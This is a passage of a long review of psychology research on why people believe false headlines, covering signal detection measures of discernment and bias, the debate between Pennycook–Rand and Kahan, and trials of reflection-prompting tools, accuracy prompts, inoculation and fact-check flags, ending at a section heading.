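Someone who dismisses every headline as false never falls for a false one, but she also rejects every true one. Psychologists therefore measure both discernment, which is how well a person tells true statements from false ones, and response bias, which is a general tendency to answer "true" or "false" whatever the statement. Both measures come from signal detection theory.

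The hit rate (*H*) is the share of true headlines that a person judges true, and the false-alarm rate (*FA*) is the share of false headlines that she judges true. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, define discernment (*d*′) and response bias (*c*) as follows:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)] / 2

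The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.7) is 0.524 and *z*(0.3) is −0.524. A *d*′ of zero means the person is guessing. A positive *c* means they lean towards answering "false", and a negative *c* means they lean towards answering "true".

Suppose a reader judges 70 percent of true headlines and 30 percent of false ones to be true. Her *d*′ is 0.524 + 0.524 = 1.05, and her *c* is zero. The table compares her performance without a tool to her performance with each of two imaginary tools. The last column assumes she sees equal numbers of true and false headlines.

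| | *H* | *FA* | *d*′ | *c* | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% |
| A tool that makes her suspicious | 50% | 15% | 1.04 | 0.52 | 67.5% |
| A tool that improves her judgement | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |

A tool that makes a reader more suspicious can halve the number of false headlines she believes and still leave her with fewer correct answers overall, because she also rejects more true headlines. In a trial that used only false headlines, this tool could score higher than one that improves her judgement.

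### Too little thinking, or too much loyalty

The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people believe false news mainly because they don't stop to think. In their studies, people who scored high on Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines suited their own party. Their account also fits the finding that people believe more false news when asked to rely on their emotions.

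Dan Kahan argues that people often use deliberation to defend beliefs that show loyalty to their group. They have an interest in holding such beliefs, and those who reason well are better at defending them. A resident whose friends all oppose the Mill Road bus lane would use extra thinking time to find reasons to oppose it too. In an experiment reported in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013), the people with the highest reflection scores were the most likely to reason in ways that favoured their ideology. Kahan adds in a later paper, *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, that people who do best on tests of System 2 reasoning disagree most about climate change and gun control.

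Most of the evidence on both sides consists of correlations with test scores, which can't show what deliberation itself does. In an experiment that varies deliberation, the two accounts predict different effects on belief:

| Headline | If people think too little | If deliberation protects identity |
|---|---|---|
| False, suits the reader's party | Less belief | More belief |
| False, suits the other party | Less belief | Less belief |
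| True, suits the reader's party | No less belief | More belief |
| True, suits the other party | No less belief | Less belief |

False headlines that suit the other party can't separate the accounts. The most informative cases are welcome falsehoods and unwelcome truths.

### Headlines judged twice

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, ran this experiment with the two-response method. They recruited 1,012 Americans online and showed each 16 actual headlines from social media, half of them true and half false. Half of the true headlines and half of the false ones favoured Democrats, and the rest favoured Republicans.

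About 600 participants judged twice whether each headline accurately described a real event. The first time, they had seven seconds, the average reading time in a pre-test, and had to remember five dots while they judged. The second time, they had no time limit and nothing to remember. The other 400 or so participants judged each headline once, with no time limit.

After deliberating, people believed fewer false headlines but about as many true ones. The gap between belief in true and false headlines widened by 0.36 in log odds. A reader who believed 70 percent of true headlines both times, and 30 percent of false ones when hurried, would believe about 23 percent of false ones after deliberating. Her *d*′ would rise from 1.05 to 1.26 and her *c* from 0 to 0.11, so she would be more discerning and slightly more suspicious.

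Political polarisation did not change. People were more willing to believe headlines that suited their party, by almost the same margin on both attempts (the coefficient for the change was 0.004).

The difference between the hurried first answers and those of people who answered only once is even harder to reconcile with Kahan's account. Hurried people believed more false headlines, whichever party the headlines favoured, and fewer true headlines that favoured the opposing party. Time to think apparently made people more willing to accept unwelcome news when it was true. Bago and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

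People who answered only once also did better on unwelcome headlines than those who had first given a quick answer did on their second attempt. The same happened in a pre-test in which 623 people judged politically neutral headlines. Committing to a quick answer seems to have made people reluctant to change it. A flag on a post may likewise help a reader less if she has already made up her mind about it.

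High scorers on the reflection test were better at telling true from false even on the hurried first attempt, and their advantage grew when they had time to think. Some of what makes reflective people hard to fool must therefore operate before they deliberate, as De Neys would expect.

The participants believed few of the false headlines to begin with, a problem that Kahan had raised about such studies. Bago and colleagues accept that they may have missed the people most easily misled. Obviously false headlines are also hard to rationalize, so the experiment may have been too easy a test for the lack-of-thinking account.

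### Deadlines, memory tasks and reading time

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) tested time pressure without a memory task in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*. They asked 760 Americans to judge 16 true and 16 false headlines, and paid them five pence for each correct answer. Half of the participants had six seconds per headline, slightly less than the median time in a pilot.

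The hurried participants got 69.6 percent right, compared with 72.7 percent for the others. Their discernment was also lower, at 1.17 compared with 1.44 on the model's scale. Both groups had a similar response bias towards "false". Unlike in the headline study by Bago and colleagues, the deadline made people worse at judging true headlines as well as false ones.

The result supports the third premise, but the effect is small, at three percentage points, or about one headline in 32. Under time pressure, people were still more likely to believe headlines that suited their politics and much more likely to believe headlines that seemed familiar, though familiarity had slightly less effect than it did without the deadline.

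In a study by Puebla and colleagues, a memory task without a deadline had no detectable effect on how well people told true headlines from false ones. The 634 participants, nearly all of them students in Chile, judged headlines about COVID-19, half of them while keeping a five-digit number in mind. Their *d*′ was 2.76 with the number and 2.78 without it. The headlines were easy, since participants believed only about 9 percent of the false ones, so there was little room for the memory task to make their judgments worse. Participants also took about 0.7 seconds longer per headline when they had a number to remember, so they may have deliberated as much as usual, only more slowly.

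Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, tested people in daily life rather than in a survey session. For two weeks, 110 people received three notifications a day on their phones, each with a headline that a major outlet had just published. GPT-4 had altered some of the headlines to make them false. Sometimes people could read the headline for only seven seconds, but they could then take as long as they liked to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5.

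The reading limit raised the ratings of false headlines by 0.22 points and did not reliably change the ratings of true ones. This matches the pattern that Bago and colleagues found. However, Shevchenko's participants had unlimited time to deliberate and were only short of time to read, so they may have missed the detail that GPT-4 had changed. The deadlines in the other headline experiments were also close to typical reading times, so some of the apparent benefit of deliberation may come from having time to read the whole headline.

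### Slanted headlines and loyal readers

The Mill Road post is what researchers call hyperpartisan news, which covers real events misleadingly and with a strong political slant.

*Beyond "fake news"* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021) included such headlines in a study of 1,973 Americans recruited through the survey platforms MTurk and Lucid. According to one headline, Donald Trump had said "stupid things" on Fox and prosecutors had used them against him in court within two hours. Trump had made an admission about his former lawyer, but the headline left out what he had said. About half the participants judged whether each headline described a real event in an accurate *and unbiased* way, while the others said whether they would share it.

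If deliberation helps people protect their identity, more reflective people should be better at convincing themselves that slanted headlines from their own side are fair. The table shows how scores on a seven-question reflection test correlated with judging slanted headlines to be accurate and unbiased.

| Participants | Slanted towards their side | Slanted towards the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred Clinton, MTurk | −0.04 | −0.26 |
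| Preferred Clinton, Lucid | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| Preferred Trump, MTurk | −0.21 | −0.32 |
| Preferred Trump, Lucid | −0.20 | −0.15 |

None of the correlations is positive, so reflective people were not more taken in by their own side's slant. Among people who preferred Clinton, the correlations of −0.04 and −0.10 could both be chance, so there is no reliable sign that reflection protected them from it. Reflective people in this group mainly resisted slant that came from opponents.

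The results for true headlines give Kahan's account some support. On MTurk, more reflective Trump supporters were less likely to accept true headlines that favoured Democrats (correlation −0.21), but on Lucid the correlation was only −0.07. Ross and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more than it hurts, though they allow that politics sometimes makes it ineffective. Their study measured people's habits of thought and did not vary how much anyone deliberated.

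The largest analysis so far suggests that each account is partly right. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 256,337 judgements by 11,561 Americans in 31 experiments. Participants were right 68 percent of the time and had no overall tendency to answer "true" or "false", although single studies leaned in either direction. In *Thinking Hard, Thinking Smart* (Lee and Chung, 2026), for instance, the 988 participants leaned towards "true" when they had seen no fact-check. In the pooled data, people with higher reflection scores were clearly better at telling true from false, but they also had a somewhat stronger tendency to believe headlines that suited their party. Sultan and colleagues advise caution about the second result because the effect was modest and large studies by other teams had failed to find it.

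The two results are compatible because discernment and partisanship are different quantities. Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023), in *Truth sensitivity and partisan bias in responses to misinformation*, describe partisan bias as a lower threshold for accepting information that fits one's ideology. Take a reader whose *d*′ is 1.05 for all political news but whose *c* is −0.3 for welcome headlines and 0.3 for unwelcome ones. Working backwards through the formulas gives these rates:

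| | True headlines she believes | False headlines she believes |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 80% | 41% |
| Unwelcome | 59% | 21% |

She tells true from false equally well in welcome and unwelcome news, yet she believes twice as many welcome falsehoods as unwelcome ones. Deliberation could improve her discernment (*d*′) without closing that gap, roughly as happened in the headline experiments. PsyPost, a psychology news site, quotes Gawronski as attributing the gap to overconfidence and a failure to recognise the limits of one's knowledge.

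### Arguments about climate change

Many people can judge headlines from general knowledge, but longer arguments on technical subjects are harder to judge. In *Reasoning about climate change* (2023), Bago, Rand and Pennycook gave Americans six arguments to read, three supporting the view that humans are causing harmful climate change and three opposing it. An opposing argument might be that twentieth-century temperatures were within the natural range of the past 3,000 years, with citations to several scientific papers and their dates.

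The two studies had 1,007 and 1,266 participants. Some people had 28 seconds per argument and a dot pattern to remember, while others read and answered freely. Everyone rated their agreement from 0 to 100. Participants also reported their party and, separately, their existing beliefs about climate change. Earlier work had often confused the two, although many Republicans accept that humans affect the climate.

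The table shows how much higher or lower agreement with the *opposing* arguments was among people who could deliberate than among people who could not.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All who accept climate change | −8.1 | −8.5 |
| All who deny it | +13.2 | +10.1 |
| Republicans who accept it | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| Republicans who deny it | +14.3 | +13.8 |

Deliberation brought people's verdicts closer to what they already believed, but it did not increase the influence of party affiliation once the researchers had taken those beliefs into account. This counts against Kahan's account. The findings are also discouraging for tool designers, because people who denied climate change became more convinced by misleading arguments when they had time to think about them.

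The average effect of deliberation therefore depends on who is reading. About 15 percent of the participants denied climate change. With the figures from the first study, the average change in agreement with the misleading arguments is 0.85 × (−8.1) + 0.15 × 13.2, or about −5 points, so deliberation reduced agreement overall. With the same two effects, deliberation would have increased agreement if more than about 38 percent of the readers had been deniers. A tool that looks helpful when tested on the general public could still do harm in a forum where most members share a false belief.

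Deliberation did not significantly change how people rated the arguments *supporting* climate science. The researchers suspected that people had heard these arguments before and already had an opinion. In a further survey of 4,733 people, the supporting arguments were more familiar, and deliberation strengthened the influence of existing beliefs most for unfamiliar arguments.

Moving towards one's existing beliefs need not be irrational. Suppose two people both think there is a 70 percent chance that a website is reliable. A reliable site reports the truth, and an unreliable one is equally likely to say either thing. One reader is 95 percent sure that humans are warming the climate, while the other thinks the chance is only 10 percent. Both then read on the site that humans are not responsible. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the site is reliable becomes:

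Confident reader: (0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.19

Doubtful reader: (0.90 × 0.7) / (0.90 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.81

Each person has reasoned correctly from what they believed, and they now disagree about the website as well as the climate. Bago and colleagues think their participants were probably making the same kind of honest effort. But they admit that people who only wanted to defend their old opinions could have given the same ratings, and that party loyalty may have shaped those opinions long before the experiment.

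### Thinking time is not rhetoric

Nearly all of these experiments varied how long people could think, how much else they had to remember, or how long they could read. None showed people the same claim in both loaded and plain wording. The experiments can support the premise that deliberation reduces error, but they are not evidence that rhetoric caused the errors or that it works on the fast system. People in a hurry might believe a false headline because they misread it or had no time to recall a relevant fact.

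*How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims* (Petrova, 2026), a PsyPost article, reports two experiments that are an exception because they changed the message. When a political story was not what readers expected from the outlet, they thought harder about it and rejected more false claims. This suggests that something on the page can start deliberation and improve judgement. But the surprise came from which outlet published the story. A reader who expects the shopkeeper to be angry won't be surprised by "butcher", so the word may not make them think harder.

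A direct test of loaded wording under time pressure could include both true and false claims about Mill Road. If loaded wording works on the fast system, it should make readers more willing to accept claims against the council, whether true or false, especially when they are hurried. This would lower *c*. Sultan and colleagues' time-pressure experiment gives some reason to doubt that extra time would undo such a shift, because party influenced *c* just as strongly in people who had as much time as they wanted. The effect of loaded wording may differ from that of party, but nobody has shown this.

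### When deliberation cannot help

An extra minute of thought will not expose the shopkeeper's invented survey, because a reader can only check a claim against what she knows. In the 2024 meta-analysis, formal education made no reliable difference to how well people told true headlines from false ones, but people did better when a headline came with its source. The comparison between headlines with and without sources was largely between different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits the idea that readers often need extra information more than extra time to think.

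Deliberation can mislead people who start from false beliefs, as it did people who denied climate change. Someone who wrongly thinks that nearly all of Mill Road's customers come by car will find the "death sentence" claim more plausible the more carefully she works out the effects of losing the parking.

What people think about also matters. In *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026), about 128 people wrote down reasons why ambiguous headlines might be true, or reasons why they might be false, then rated the headlines' credibility. Those who had written reasons for believing the headlines gave higher ratings, but no group was detectably better at telling real headlines from fake ones. Some participants may have matched their ratings to their reasons because they thought the researchers expected it. Even so, the experiment shows how effortful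 thinking can change people's beliefs without helping them tell true from false.

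## Do tools that prompt readers to reflect protect them?

The fourth premise behind Vigil is that a tool can get readers to deliberate in time. Trials of similar tools have measured three different outcomes: whether readers feel they are thinking critically, whether they can spot a manipulative technique, and whether they judge truth better. A tool can improve one without improving the others. A reader of the Mill Road post might feel careful, correctly mark "butcher" as loaded language, and still believe the shopkeeper's invented survey.

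### ClarifAI and its questionnaire

ClarifAI follows Kahneman's theory more closely than most such tools. Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues designed it to nudge news readers into analytical thinking (*Think Fast, Think Slow, Think Critical*, 2024). A language model looks for propaganda in an article, and the tool explains what the model finds. The researchers found in an online experiment that ClarifAI encouraged more critical reading, and they stress the value of the explanations.

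Members of the same team then built a browser extension called Apollolytics, which Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested in *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*. The reader selects some text, right-clicks and asks for an analysis. GPT-4o looks for the same 14 techniques as Vigil, and the extension highlights and explains the passages where it finds them. The extension can also add context by having a language model run up to three Google searches about a statement, ignore websites that Media Bias/Fact Check, a ratings site, rates as questionable, and write a short factual summary with sources.

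GPT-4o's instructions define an appeal to authority as a passage that treats a claim as true because a "valid authority or expert" backs it. Their example is a statement by the World Health Organization that a new medicine is the most effective treatment for a disease. By that definition, many ordinary citations of experts count as propaganda.

To measure critical thinking, the Zurich researchers turned six features from Kahneman's account of the two systems into questions. After reading an article, people placed themselves on a seven-point scale for each:

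| Feature | Fast end (1) | Slow end (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A quick skim | A slow, careful read |
| Processing | Absorbing several details at once | Focusing on one detail at a time |
| Control | Spontaneous thoughts | Deliberate thoughts |
| Effort | Easy and automatic | Significant mental effort |
| Nature | Connecting details instinctively | Applying rules or criteria |
| Adaptability | Sticking to first impressions | Regularly updating one's thoughts |

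### Five groups and three articles

Hoferer and colleagues tested whether the gain would last once people no longer had the tool. They recruited 506 native English speakers with no background in media or political studies and randomly assigned them to five groups. Each group got a different preparation, and then everyone read Article 2 without the tool. A week later, 424 of them returned and read Article 3, again without the tool.

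| Group | Preparation | People | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 100 | 82 |
| 2 | An overview of the 14 techniques | 103 | 86 |
| 3 | Article 1 with highlights and explanations | 102 | 81 |
| 4 | Article 1 with highlights and context | 101 | 87 |
| 5 | Article 1 with highlights, explanations and context | 100 | 88 |

While they had the tool, all three tool groups scored higher on the questionnaire than the control group. The differences, calculated from the published test statistics, were about 0.33 standard deviations for group 3, 0.28 for group 4 and 0.52 for group 5. On Article 2, the tool groups' scores fell sharply, and the five groups no longer differed significantly. A week later there was still no consistent difference. The group that had seen context without explanations differed from the control group (p = 0.033), but with ten pairs of groups to compare, one such result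 could easily be due to chance.

Hoferer and colleagues conclude that the tool increased critical thinking during use and that people had leaned on it as a "crutch". But they found the gain by comparing the tool groups' scores on Article 1 with the control group's scores on Article 2. When the tool groups moved on to Article 2, their scores dropped, and all the groups scored alike. The same results would appear if the tool did nothing and Article 1 simply made people read more carefully.

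Hoferer and colleagues matched the articles for reading difficulty, but equally difficult articles can differ in how much they provoke a reader. The tool groups also read Article 1 first, when they were fresher. A group reading Article 1 without the tool would have shown whether the tool made the difference. The earlier ClarifAI experiment makes it more likely that the tool had some effect of its own. But Hoferer and colleagues found no significant differences among the three groups that used the tool on the same article, so their data don't show that adding explanations to context made a difference.

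People in the tool groups also reported that the tool had made them more aware of propaganda techniques, but they were no better than the others at identifying which statements from the articles contained propaganda. The test was flawed because the tool itself had supplied the "propagandistic" statements, so a reader who correctly rejected one of GPT-4o's mistakes would have lost a point.

Some public accounts of the project are more favorable. The University of Zurich's *ClarifAI* page says that the tool helps people "become more thoughtful readers", which suggests a lasting change. The *Apollolytics* page from DIZH, the project's funder, says that people with access to the tool were better able to identify propaganda, although the detection test in the paper it cites showed no such improvement.

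The lack of a lasting effect matters less for Vigil if a reader keeps the extension installed, because it only needs to work while she is reading. It would matter if she used it only now and then, or if she encountered most persuasion in conversation, in print or in a phone app where the extension doesn't run.

### Whether people can report their own slow thinking

Even a clean comparison would not have shown what the six answers measure. A tool that adds notes to an article gives people more to read, so they should report reading more slowly and with more effort even if the notes are useless. If the speed and effort answers each rose by one point and the other four stayed the same, the average would rise by a third of a point, and the researchers would record more critical thinking. The question about rules or criteria has a similar problem, because the tool has just given its users a set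 of criteria. Hoferer and colleagues suggest that using the tool made people interact more with the article, and they want future experiments to require equal engagement from every group.

Averaging the answers also assumes that the six features go together, which critics of the two-system theories dispute and many defenders no longer claim. Each question puts fast and slow thinking at opposite ends of one scale, although Kahneman describes both systems as active at once. A reader can instantly dislike the council because of the word "butcher" while slowly working out how many customers the shops might lose, but she would have to report one number for both.

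People may also be unable to observe in themselves what the questionnaire is meant to measure. If a loaded word sways someone without his noticing, he cannot report it. He can report that he tried to be careful, and if he has just used a tool for critical thinking, he has an obvious reason to say so.

None of the questions is about the quality of the thinking, either. In the climate experiment, people who denied climate change found misleading arguments more convincing when they had time to think, yet they could truthfully have chosen the slow end of every scale. Hoferer and colleagues define critical thinking as rational, sceptical and unbiased evaluation of facts and arguments. Someone who searched slowly, effortfully and by fixed rules for reasons to hate a bus lane would score well on their questionnaire without meeting that definition.

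They list self-report among the study's weaknesses and propose eye-tracking, neurological studies and longer observation. Eye-tracking could show that people spent longer on a highlighted sentence, but not what they thought of it. It would be cheaper to compare strong and weak arguments, as the persuasion researchers did. Half the readers would get an article with strong arguments against the bus lane, and the other half one with weak arguments. Suppose that, without the tool, opposition averages 60 after the strong version and 55 after the weak one. If the tool makes people examine the arguments, the gap should widen, perhaps to 62 and 45. If it only makes them suspicious, both figures should fall by about the same amount, perhaps to 50 and 45.

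### Learning to spot bias and propaganda

Other researchers have had more success in teaching people to recognise slanted writing. In *Enhancing Media Literacy*, Spinde, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed people news with labels that marked biased text, then tested them on unlabelled news about new topics. Labels from human annotators improved detection of bias by 0.42 standard deviations compared with a control group, and labels from an AI system improved it by 0.23. People learned most reliably when the labels marked the biased phrases themselves.

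The experiment by Hoferer and colleagues was too small to rule out a similar effect, although its detection test seems to contradict this finding. With 100 people in each of two groups, a standard test would detect a true difference of 0.23 standard deviations less than 40% of the time. It would detect a difference of 0.42 more than 80% of the time, so the Zurich tool probably did not teach people as well as the human labels did.

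Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Persuasion Techniques in Online Propaganda*, also trained people with annotated examples of manipulative text and guidance on analysing similar cases. People got better at identifying propaganda and the techniques in it, though more for some techniques than others. It made no difference whether the researchers credited the annotations to experts or to AI. Participants judged a text by its content, by what they took to be the author's intention, or by their own ideology on the topic. Someone who judges by ideology may learn to name the techniques but find them mainly in opponents' posts.

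These experiments measured success by whether readers agreed with an annotator about what counts as bias or propaganda. That skill can help readers see how a writer is trying to influence them, but they can have it and still be wrong about what is true.

### Accuracy prompts

An accuracy prompt directs people's attention to truth without mentioning rhetoric. For example, a researcher asks people to rate whether one unrelated headline is accurate before they look through a set of headlines. Researchers usually then measure which headlines people say they would share. The more willing people are to share true headlines than false ones, the better their discernment in sharing.

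The group that developed the prompts pooled 20 of its own experiments, with 26,863 people. The prompts improved discernment, mainly by making people about 10 percent less willing to share false headlines. An outside team repeated an early experiment with COVID-19 headlines and found no effect among the first 701 people, but a small one after adding 882 more. The gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines was then 0.14 standard deviations with the prompt and 0.10 without it.

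Some writers take these results as support for the two-system account. Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, calls an accuracy-prompt experiment "direct behavioural evidence that System 2 engagement is the operative variable". The experiment showed that people shared less misinformation after a prompt, but not that they had thought more slowly or with more effort.

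Pennycook and Rand, who helped to develop the prompts, emphasize inattention as a reason people share false headlines. People are fairly good at judging whether headlines are true when a researcher asks them, and most say they want to share only accurate news. But their choices about what to share often don't reflect what they know, apparently because they are thinking about something else, such as what will amuse their friends. A prompt could then work by getting them to ask themselves whether a headline is true. Answering that need not take much deliberation, since even people who were hurried and had to remember dots could tell many true headlines from false ones.

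In the pooled experiments, the prompts had a larger effect on people who were more reflective and more attentive. If the prompts made people think slowly when they otherwise wouldn't, one might expect the least reflective people to gain most. The two-system reading could still be right if unreflective people ignored the prompts. Researchers could test that reading by giving people a prompt and then a memory task to do while they choose what to share. The task should remove much of the prompt's effect if the prompt works through deliberation, but leave most of it if the prompt only changes what people attend to.

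Madhyastha's own model also casts some doubt on the idea that deeper thinking protects people. The model uses equations to describe how readers with limited memory and attention update their beliefs. It implies that a reader who thinks about what a writer wants her to believe about other people's opinions may be more easily misled by phrases such as "everyone knows" than a reader who takes the words literally. The shopkeeper's "a bus lane nobody wants" is one such phrase. This is a prediction from a model, not a finding about readers, but a trial of a reflection tool could test it.

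The larger limitation for Vigil is that the outcome measured is sharing. Someone who decides not to share the Mill Road post may still believe it and vote accordingly.

### Inoculation against emotional manipulation

Inoculation, the idea behind FallacyCheck, is often a short video that teaches people about emotional language. This should suit Vigil's designers, because it trains people to notice the kind of wording that Vigil highlights.

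*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024) reports five studies in which 7,286 people judged true and false headlines with more or less emotional wording. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, watching an inoculation video made people better at identifying emotional manipulation, but it helped them tell true headlines from false ones only when they got an accuracy prompt first. The researchers suggest that people tend to overlook accuracy on social media, so they may not use what they have learned about emotional language to judge whether a headline is true.

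The combination improved readers' discernment by increasing their belief in true headlines. This isn't the protection against falsehood that people usually expect from inoculation.

Even a reader who applies the lesson benefits only as far as emotional wording distinguishes false headlines from true ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of false headlines and 40 percent of true ones use emotional language. A reader who rejects every emotional headline and accepts the rest will believe 60 percent of true headlines and 40 percent of false ones. She will be right 60 percent of the time, with a *d*′ of 0.51. The reader in the earlier example, who had no tool, was right 70 percent of the time. If 90 percent of false headlines and only 10 percent of true ones were emotional, the same rule would make her right 90 percent of the time.

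A highlight on loaded language has the same limit. In the Mill Road post, "butcher" and "spineless" appear beside a claim about 40 parking spaces that may well be true. A designer who wants the highlights to improve readers' beliefs has to show that such words appear much more often around false claims than true ones in what people actually read.

Other evidence on inoculation is more favourable. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a reanalysis of 33 studies with more than 37,000 participants, which found that inoculation improved discernment between reliable and unreliable news without making people more suspicious in general. The findings may differ partly because "unreliable" can describe an item that uses a manipulative technique as well as one that is false. If the test items are unreliable because they use a technique people have just learned about, people can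 answer correctly just by recognising it.

### More time without more accuracy

Some tools try to make readers reflect by asking them questions. *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with others by testing 98 people on 40 general-knowledge claims, each with a correct answer. Participants first judged each claim true or false, and could then ask for advice and change their answer. Having to judge first is itself a mild form of cognitive forcing. Participants asked for advice 77 percent of the time.

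The researchers had written the advice in eight styles. The "Oracle" style stated the most important evidence, "Scaffold Explanation" led people through it step by step, and "Socratic Questioning" consisted of questions about what was missing. For the claim that Phil Knight created the company ASICS, for example, the evidence was that he co-founded Nike, and the question was how Nike and ASICS were connected.

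Across all styles, advice raised accuracy from 56 to 72 percent. A plain statement of the evidence or a step-by-step explanation raised it by about 22 points. The Socratic questions produced no detectable improvement, though they took people 18 seconds longer per claim than the plain statement. The researchers note that people who couldn't answer the questions kept their original opinions. Confidence rose after every style of advice, including the Socratic questions, so some people became more confident without becoming more accurate.

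Sabouri and colleagues call their study exploratory, and they tested each style on a different set of five claims, so some of the differences between styles may be due to the claims. The overall gain is also hard to interpret because 26 of the 40 claims were false. Answering "false" every time would have scored 65 percent, better than participants did before they saw any advice. Advice that only made people more suspicious would therefore have raised their scores. This might help explain the odd result that advice containing deliberate absurdities improved accuracy by almost 18 points.

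If the result for the Socratic questions holds up, it is a problem for tools that only try to produce reflection. The reader of the Mill Road post could spend 18 seconds on the question "How does the expert know?" and be no better protected than before. The kind of thinking may matter as well as the amount. In PsyPost's *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation*, the researcher Biddlestone says that brainteaser-style reflective thinking did not reliably reduce susceptibility in his team's work and sometimes went with stronger conspiracy beliefs. A willingness to consider that one is wrong seemed to matter more. The brainteaser finding fits poorly with the pooled headline data, in which reflective people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, though conspiracy beliefs and headlines are different tests.

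### What the other browser tools measured

In *Iffy-Or-Not*, 18 people used an online forum with and without the extension of that name, which highlights fallacies and suggests searches and questions. In interviews afterwards, they described themselves as more attentive to the comments they read and more cynical about them. Some liked the suggested searches, while others found that the tool didn't fit what they wanted from a forum. Its developers worry about overreliance and about the "implied truth effect", in which readers trust a comment more because it has no flag. The interviews can't show whether the greater cynicism reflects better judgement or only a stronger tendency to judge comments false.

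Fan and colleagues evaluated Skeptik with case studies, a quantitative study, usability experiments and expert reviews. They present the results as evidence that the software can identify and annotate potentially misleading passages. It flags a sentence only as something that "may be an example" of a fallacy, and readers decide whether it is one. To find out whether Skeptik helps readers judge better, researchers would need a trial with a comparison group and claims they know to be true or false.

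*I Started to Actually Develop Confidence* (2026) reports a study of 100 people in which users of a browser dashboard about bias, source quality and credibility got better at identifying false information and cross-checked sources more often. The dashboard combined several features, so the gain may have come from the information it supplied, from the cross-checking or from more careful thought.

In the table, a dash means that the outcome was not among the study's main results.

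| Study | Felt or acted more critical | Spotted techniques or bias better | Judged truth better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClarifAI (Zavolokina and colleagues) | Yes | – | – |
| Apollolytics in use (Hoferer and colleagues) | Yes, but on a different article | No | – |
| Apollolytics afterwards (Hoferer and colleagues) | No | No | – |
| Bias labels (Spinde and colleagues) | – | Yes | – |
| Annotated examples (Xiao and colleagues) | – | Yes | – |
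| Emotion video alone | – | Yes | No |
| Emotion video with accuracy prompt | – | – | Yes |
| Styles of advice (Sabouri and colleagues) | Confidence rose | – | Yes, in five of eight styles |
| Iffy-Or-Not | Yes, in interviews | – | – |
| News dashboard | Yes, more cross-checking | – | Yes, for false information |

The tools and training also reach readers at different times. The inoculation video comes before the headlines. A user of Apollolytics has to select a passage first, so she has probably read at least some of it, and Kang and colleagues give Vigil's users a similar button. In the experiment by Sabouri and colleagues, people received advice after they had committed to an answer, and it still helped many of them when it contained the evidence they lacked. The researchers wrote this advice by hand from passages that settled each claim, so it was better than a live tool could usually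 offer. But the result suggests that a tool with good evidence can help readers even after they have reached a judgment.

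## Do warnings and training that need no reflection protect people?

Many readers won't stop to think, even when a tool prompts them to. A designer who accepts the two-system account could instead aim the protection at the fast system, with a warning that people understand at a glance or training that changes their first reaction. The fourth premise, that a tool can get readers to deliberate in time, would then matter less, because the tool would only have to influence readers before they act on what they have read.

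### A stop sign and the word "fake"

In December 2016 Facebook began to put a caution sign and the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" under some articles. A year later it dropped the flag as ineffective. Moravec, Kim and Dennis, in *Appealing to Sense and Sensibility*, suspected that the design was too weak, so they changed one part of the flag for each of Kahneman's systems. For the fast system, they replaced the caution sign with a stop sign, which American adults recognise without effort. For the slow system, they changed "Disputed" to "Declared Fake", which they expected readers to find more persuasive on reflection.

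In a preliminary test, 44 people saw the stop sign and the text separately, for either one second or five, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each indicated fake news. The stop sign scored 3.3 after one second and 3.0 after five, a difference that could be due to chance. The text's score rose from 3.5 to 4.0. Moravec and colleagues concluded that the stop sign works mainly through fast thinking and that the text needs slow thinking for its full effect. But even after one second, the text scored slightly higher than the stop sign, so people can take in a couple of plain words at a glance too.

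In the main experiment, 398 participants rated how believable they found 12 headlines about abortion and Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care. They first rated four unflagged headlines mixed with four that carried one of the flags in the table. They then read a short message explaining that the flag appeared only if at least two fact-checking organisations agreed, and rated four more flagged headlines. The last two columns show how much each flag lowered belief on a seven-point scale, compared with unflagged headlines.

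| Icon | Text | Before the explanation | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution sign (Facebook's flag) | Disputed | −0.29 | −0.62 |
| Stop sign | Disputed | −0.50 | −0.59 |
| Caution sign | Declared fake | −0.55 | −0.82 |
| Stop sign | Declared fake | −1.00 | −1.40 |

The flag with both changes was about twice as effective as the flags with only one. The explanation significantly strengthened every flag except the one that paired the stop sign with Facebook's wording. Moravec and colleagues had predicted this. In their theory, the instant reaction to a stop sign comes from years of experience, so a paragraph of text cannot change it, but people can use what they have just learned when they think slowly.

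### Whether the flags need two systems to explain them

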